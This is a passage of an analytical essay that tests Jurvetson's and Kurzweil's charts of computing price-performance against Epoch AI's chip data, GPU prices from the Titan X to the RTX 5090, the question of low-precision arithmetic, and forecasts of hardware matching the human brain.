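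Kurzweil's curve starts at 10^−5 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900, so an improvement of 10^22 implies 10^17 today. As another check, doubling the Titan X's figure every year gives only about 10^16 by 2026. Jurvetson said which chips were unreleased, but the 10^22 figure includes them.

### Another 20 years, and who profits

Jurvetson forecasts that the trend "will continue for the next 20 years as it has for the past 120". He wrote this in 2021 and repeated it in 2023 and 2024, which moved the end date from 2041 to 2044. He calls it the best assumption for business planning. Unlike his 2004 forecast, it doesn't depend on a particular successor to silicon, though he expects analog chips to bring further gains.

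Jurvetson gives two doubling times, two years and one year, and doesn't specify which the forecast assumes. Over 20 years, doubling every two years gives a thousandfold improvement, while doubling every year gives a millionfold. In the 2025 talk he summarised the trend as a doubling every year, and said that lately it had come largely from changes in chip architecture.

One of his readers reported that the chip designer Jim Keller had said a circuit now shrinks to 0.6 of its former area every two years, which raises density by about 29 percent a year. For price-performance to double every year, better designs and lower costs would have to raise it by another 55 percent a year. Replacing CPUs with GPUs, and GPUs with ASICs, brought large gains, but designers can remove a CPU's overhead only once. Keller also thought that a switch could eventually shrink from a billion atoms to about a thousand.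 That millionfold reduction would allow 20 doublings of density, but at 29 percent a year they would take 54 years.

Jurvetson is an investor in the companies that made several of the newest chips on the chart. In a press release, Mythic (2025) described him as its first investor, said that he had recently rejoined its board, and listed both Tesla and Mythic among the early investments made by the partners of his firm, Future Ventures. In the same release, he praised Mythic for outperforming "all digital chips on calculations/$", which is what the chart measures. He has disclosed the Mythic investment on his blog, where he also wrote that he had never invested in NVIDIA and had added its chips without the company's knowledge.

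His financial interests therefore can't explain why GPUs lead the chart from about 2010. They matter more for the later dots, because the Tesla and Mythic chips have no published prices and he had to use his own judgement about companies he had backed. That doesn't show that he favoured them, since his guess for Google's TPU, a competitor to both, was also too generous.

### Whether operations per dollar track intelligence

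In 2021, Pantone objected mainly to the chart's measure, operations per dollar. He accepted that it had tracked progress in AI since 2012, but doubted that its exponential growth would mean exponential growth in intelligence. The chart doesn't capture improvements that reduce the number of operations a task needs. For example, a network that skips most of its connections may do the same job with far less arithmetic. He also cited a projection that training a standard network to an error rate below 5 percent on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, would cost more than $100 billion. He proposed measuring the cost of solving an agreed set of tasks instead.

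Jurvetson agreed with most of Pantone's predictions but saw little value in a measure that depends on the task. He defended the chart's measure for "its universal application to computation", which he said was why it had lasted so long. He also expected people to build superhuman AI by training it, before they understood the brain well enough to copy or greatly improve it.

This is a fair defence of the chart as a history of hardware, since no test of AI could include a tabulating machine from 1900. It doesn't answer the objection about intelligence, and Jurvetson's figures partly support Pantone. In the 2025 talk he said the computation used for each AI model had grown about tenfold a year for ten years, while the computation a dollar buys had doubled every year. The remaining factor of five a year must have come mainly from bigger budgets. Over the decade, cheaper computation would have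 contributed a factor of about 1,000 and higher spending a factor of nearly 10 million. Neither factor includes better algorithms, which Jurvetson thought were improving faster than the hardware.

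## How well the GPU-era figures fit the curve

Jurvetson's posts give a doubling time for computing power per dollar of two years on average since 1900, and one year in recent decades. The two-year figure matches the historical data reasonably well. Kurzweil's fitted curve doubles about 48 times between 1900 and 2000, or once every 2.1 years. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated the century's gain at between 1 trillion and 5 trillion times, which works out to a doubling every 2.4 to 2.5 years.

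Nearly all of those doublings came before anyone used a GPU for general computing, so they don't show how fast the curve has risen since. The two rates predict very different values for recent years, and there are now enough prices to check which fits better.

### What buyers of AI chips got for their money

The best data come from a 2026 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It covers 24 chips from six companies. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch multiplied each chip's performance by the number sold, added up the results and divided by what buyers had spent, in constant 2025 dollars. This gives an average performance per dollar, with each chip weighted by its share of spending.

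The chips use different number formats, so Epoch measured them in bit-operations per second, a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip scores the same for 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second as for 2,000 trillion 4-bit ones.

On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Epoch's fitted trend is 49 percent growth a year (90 percent interval: 36 to 66 percent), which doubles the figure every 1.7 years (interval: 1.4 to 2.3). The growth interval includes the 41 percent a year needed to double every two years, but the 100 percent needed to double every year is far outside it.

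Computing power per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's newest generation. Jurvetson's faster rate therefore held for about 18 months. The record is short, with only twelve quarters and one big change of generation, and the result is sensitive to the method. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40 percent a year, or a doubling every two years.

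Epoch also compared two NVIDIA chips further apart in time, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is again a doubling every 1.7 years. Doubling every year would have made it about 500 times as cost-effective, and doubling every two years 23 times.

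Earlier estimates showed even slower improvement. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that hardware near the top of the range had doubled its performance per dollar every 3.7 years up to early 2017. In 2022 Epoch put the doubling time at about 2.5 years for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and it later estimated 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Both of Epoch's estimates counted 32-bit calculations, so they left out the gains from using numbers with fewer bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts a later version of Epoch's data, restricted to GPUs used to train major AI models.

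*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such studies can't refute Kurzweil's curve because a few years of GPU data capture only one technology, on the flattening part of its S-curve, and the next technology may bring progress back to the line. The post's own fit had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. At that rate, price-performance would have risen nearly eightfold over the period of Epoch's study, but it rose 2.5-fold. Epoch's data also include ASICs from Google and Amazon, the obvious candidates for the next technology. A later technology could still restore the trend, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any slowdown, however long it lasted.

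### From the Titan X to the RTX 5090

The buyers in Epoch's data are mostly companies filling data centres. A consumer graphics card allows a simpler check because it has a public price. Jurvetson's own example is the $1,200 Titan X of August 2016, which could do 11 trillion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers and 44 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia outs new Pascal Titan X*.

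NVIDIA's top consumer card is now the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999 on 30 January 2025, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. By 1 September 2026, the cheapest new 5090 in the United States cost $4,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* described the card's successor as still only a rumour.

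NVIDIA's specifications list several peak speeds for the 5090: 104.8 trillion calculations a second at 32 bits, 838 trillion at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits. They also list 3,352 trillion at 4 bits for networks in which half the weights are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. That figure includes the skipped multiplications.

The table compares calculations per second per dollar on the two cards, in the dollars of the day.

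| Titan X format → RTX 5090 format | Gain at launch price | Doubling time | Gain at September 2026 price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit → 32-bit | 5.7× | 3.4 years | 2.3× | 8.4 years |
| 8-bit → 8-bit | 11× | 2.4 years | 4.6× | 4.6 years |
| 32-bit → 8-bit | 46× | 1.5 years | 18× | 2.4 years |
| 32-bit → 4-bit | 91× | 1.3 years | 37× | 1.9 years |
| 32-bit → 4-bit, with skipped zeros | 183× | 1.1 years | 73× | 1.6 years |

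Doubling every two years required a 19-fold gain in computing power per dollar by the 5090's launch, and doubling every year required a 360-fold gain. The card falls well short of both when the comparison uses 32-bit operations throughout. Counting its 4-bit operations instead multiplies the gain by 16, although the chip and its price are the same. Even if the count includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros, the gain is still less than a doubling every year.

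Adjusting for inflation changes the doubling time less than the choice of number format does. US consumer prices rose by about a third between the two launches, so in constant dollars the longest doubling time at launch falls from 3.4 years to 2.9, and the 4-bit doubling time falls from 1.3 years to 1.2.

The 8-bit row is probably the fairest comparison for neural networks, since both cards can run them in that format. It also gives the same result as Epoch's method, because the Titan X's bit-operation count is the same at 8 bits as at 32, and the 5090's is the same at 4 bits as at 8. At launch prices in constant dollars, the doubling time in that row is 2.2 years, close to Jurvetson's average for the century.

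GPUs have fallen much further below Kurzweil's fitted curve since the Titan X, which was about a factor of five below it in constant dollars. The 5090 at its launch price was about a factor of 500 below the curve at 32 bits and a factor of 30 below at 4 bits.

### Whether a 4-bit operation should count

Jurvetson prefers this chart to other versions of Moore's law because it shows what customers value, and customers who run neural networks do use low-precision numbers. NVIDIA has added shorter number formats in successive GPU generations, going from 16 bits to 8 and now 4. Neural networks can work with these formats because each output is a sum of many products, so small rounding errors partly cancel out.

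Calculating with shorter numbers also uses less energy. Hennessy gives 3.7 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers and 1.1 for two 16-bit ones. If a network's answers are just as good at 4 bits, the gain is real, and a chart that counted only 32-bit calculations would not show it.

However, SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, reports that models give worse answers when NVIDIA's chips serve them at 4 bits instead of 8. Many scientific simulations need 32 or 64 bits, so they gain nothing from faster 4-bit arithmetic. Short numbers also make the comparison with early machines much less exact. ENIAC added ten-digit numbers, which would each take about 33 bits, while a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values.

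Chipmakers can gain little more by lowering precision. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Low-precision figures reasonably measure what AI developers can buy today, but comparing them with 32-bit figures from 2016 makes a one-time change in customers' requirements look like a steady improvement in hardware.

### Which chip, and at what price

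Epoch's 49 percent annual growth rate describes the average purchase, while Jurvetson wants each dot to show the best machine of its day. The best chip in Epoch's study is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. That is about two and a half times the average at the end of 2025, or a little over two years of growth at Epoch's rate.

The v6e's better computing power per dollar doesn't mean the trend is speeding up, though. The chip first appears in the sales data in the third quarter of 2024, and no later chip in the study beat it, including Google's TPU v7. Over those 15 months, average computing power per dollar rose quickly, but the highest figure for any chip did not improve.

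The doubling time also depends on the starting machine. The 2023 LessWrong post extended Kurzweil's chart with AMD's RX 7600, a $270 card that does about 21.5 trillion 32-bit calculations a second. The doubling time from the Titan X to the RX 7600 is 2.2 years. But AMD's RX 480, also from 2016, did 5.8 trillion calculations a second for $199, about three times as many per dollar as the Titan X. If the RX 480 is the starting point, the doubling time is nearly five years.

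Google's lead also depends on how Epoch priced the chips. NVIDIA sells its chips to other companies, so Epoch used the sale price, which includes NVIDIA's profit. During the period studied, Google and Amazon kept their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch used what they paid their manufacturing partners. Epoch acknowledges that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value. If Google sold the v6e for two and a half times its cost, the chip would be no better value than NVIDIA's GB300. Tesla's chips on Jurvetson's chart raise the same problem.

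All of these figures are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if memory can supply numbers fast enough. Between the second and seventh generations of Google's TPU, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,300 trillion operations a second, according to Hennessy's slides. Memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold. To keep the chip busy, a program now has to do about four times as many calculations with each byte it fetches.

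Tests on real programs can rank chips differently than peak performance per dollar does. SemiAnalysis found that Google's TPU v7 served models at up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 when all three used 8-bit numbers. At 4 bits NVIDIA still led, because the v7 has no circuits for that format. A chart of achieved performance would probably rise more slowly than one of peak performance, but nobody has measurements of achieved performance on the same task going back to 2016.

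### Kurzweil's update and the human brain

Kurzweil published new data in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The table in its appendix runs from the Z2, a 1939 German computer, to Google's TPU v5e in 2023, according to the 2025 essay *Halfway to the Singularity*. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil gave the first and last values as 0.000007 and 130 billion calculations per second per constant dollar. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.6 years.

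This is faster than Jurvetson's doubling every two years, partly because the table omits the slow decades before 1939, but still much slower than a doubling every year. Kurzweil also told Science Friday that the data form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so he was no longer describing the double exponential of 2001 and 2005.

Google rented out the v5e rather than selling it, so the last dot depends on how many hours of rent count as the price of a chip. The v5e's peak speed is 393 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If Kurzweil used that speed, 130 billion operations a second per dollar implies a price of about $3,000. At Google's launch rate of $1.20 an hour, $3,000 covered about three and a half months of rent on one chip.

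AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) made a much stricter assumption for an earlier TPU, counting three years of continuous rent at $6.50 an hour, or $171,000. The v5e would cost more than $31,000 by the same method, which would lower Kurzweil's dot tenfold. The LessWrong post estimated $4,730. The pricing assumption alone can therefore move a rented chip's dot by a factor of ten.

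Even with the favourable price, Kurzweil's forecast for the human brain failed. He had expected $1,000 to buy 1 to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second between 2020 and 2023. His own figure for 2023 is 1.3 × 10^14, about 1/77 of the low end of that range.

The target of 10^16 operations a second for $1,000 is still out of reach in late 2026. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 does about 900 trillion 4-bit operations a second and cost $2,000 in October (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). A thousand dollars therefore buys 4.5 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 22 times too few. At 32 bits, the shortfall is more than 350-fold. Adjusting the original $1,000 for inflation since 1999 would roughly halve these gaps.

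At Epoch's growth rate of 49 percent a year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 4-bit operations a second in about 2034, or in 2031 if price-performance doubled every year. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought Kurzweil's target was at least ten times too high, because connections between neurons do useful work far less than 200 times a second. The 5080, which launched at $999, would have almost met a target of 10^15, but two years after Kurzweil's date.

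The forecasts for the 2040s are much further apart. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 by the mid-2040s. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes 10^15 to 10^16 as much more likely by 2045. Extrapolating from the 5080's current price at Epoch's rate gives a little under 10^18. The essay's range would require a sharp slowdown, and Kurzweil's figure an acceleration that the data since 2016 don't show.

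### Slower transistors and dearer graphics cards

Transistors have lately contributed less to gains in price-performance. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presented the first results from a processor database that his firm built with colleagues at MIT. He plotted the number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 against a doubling every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His graph covers CPUs, which are no longer at the top of Jurvetson's chart, and it doesn't include prices.

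NVIDIA's specifications suggest that consumer GPUs have a similar problem. The RTX 5090 and its predecessor, the RTX 4090, use the same 4-nanometre manufacturing process and have about 125 million transistors per square millimetre. The 5090 is 27 percent faster at 32 bits, but its chip is 23 percent larger and its power rating is 28 percent higher. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) lists the 4090's launch price as $1,599. 32-bit performance per launch dollar therefore improved by less than 2 percent in just over two years.

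Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* found the same 27 percent gain at 8 bits and attributed much of the larger advertised improvement to the new 4-bit format. Hennessy also expects less from specialised designs, because he thinks chip designers have already made most of the easy gains.

Graphics card prices rose sharply in 2026, which reduces computing power per dollar. AI data centres bought so much memory that it became scarce and expensive for everyone else. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, named the rising cost of graphics memory as one reason that card prices kept rising. Tom's Hardware found that the price of the cheapest RTX 5090 rose from $2,250 to $4,999 in the year to September. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, reported in November that graphics card prices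 had risen 35 percent in three months.

A buyer in September 2026 therefore got 60 percent less computing power per dollar from a 5090 than at the launch price. At least over a year or two, that fits badly with Jurvetson's view that the economy makes no meaningful difference to the curve. The drop wouldn't show on his chart if he plotted each machine once, at its launch price.

Epoch's trend for AI chips also does not reflect the shortage. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49 percent a year on 5 November, but the underlying sales data end in 2025, and Epoch uses a single price for nearly every chip, however long it stays on sale.
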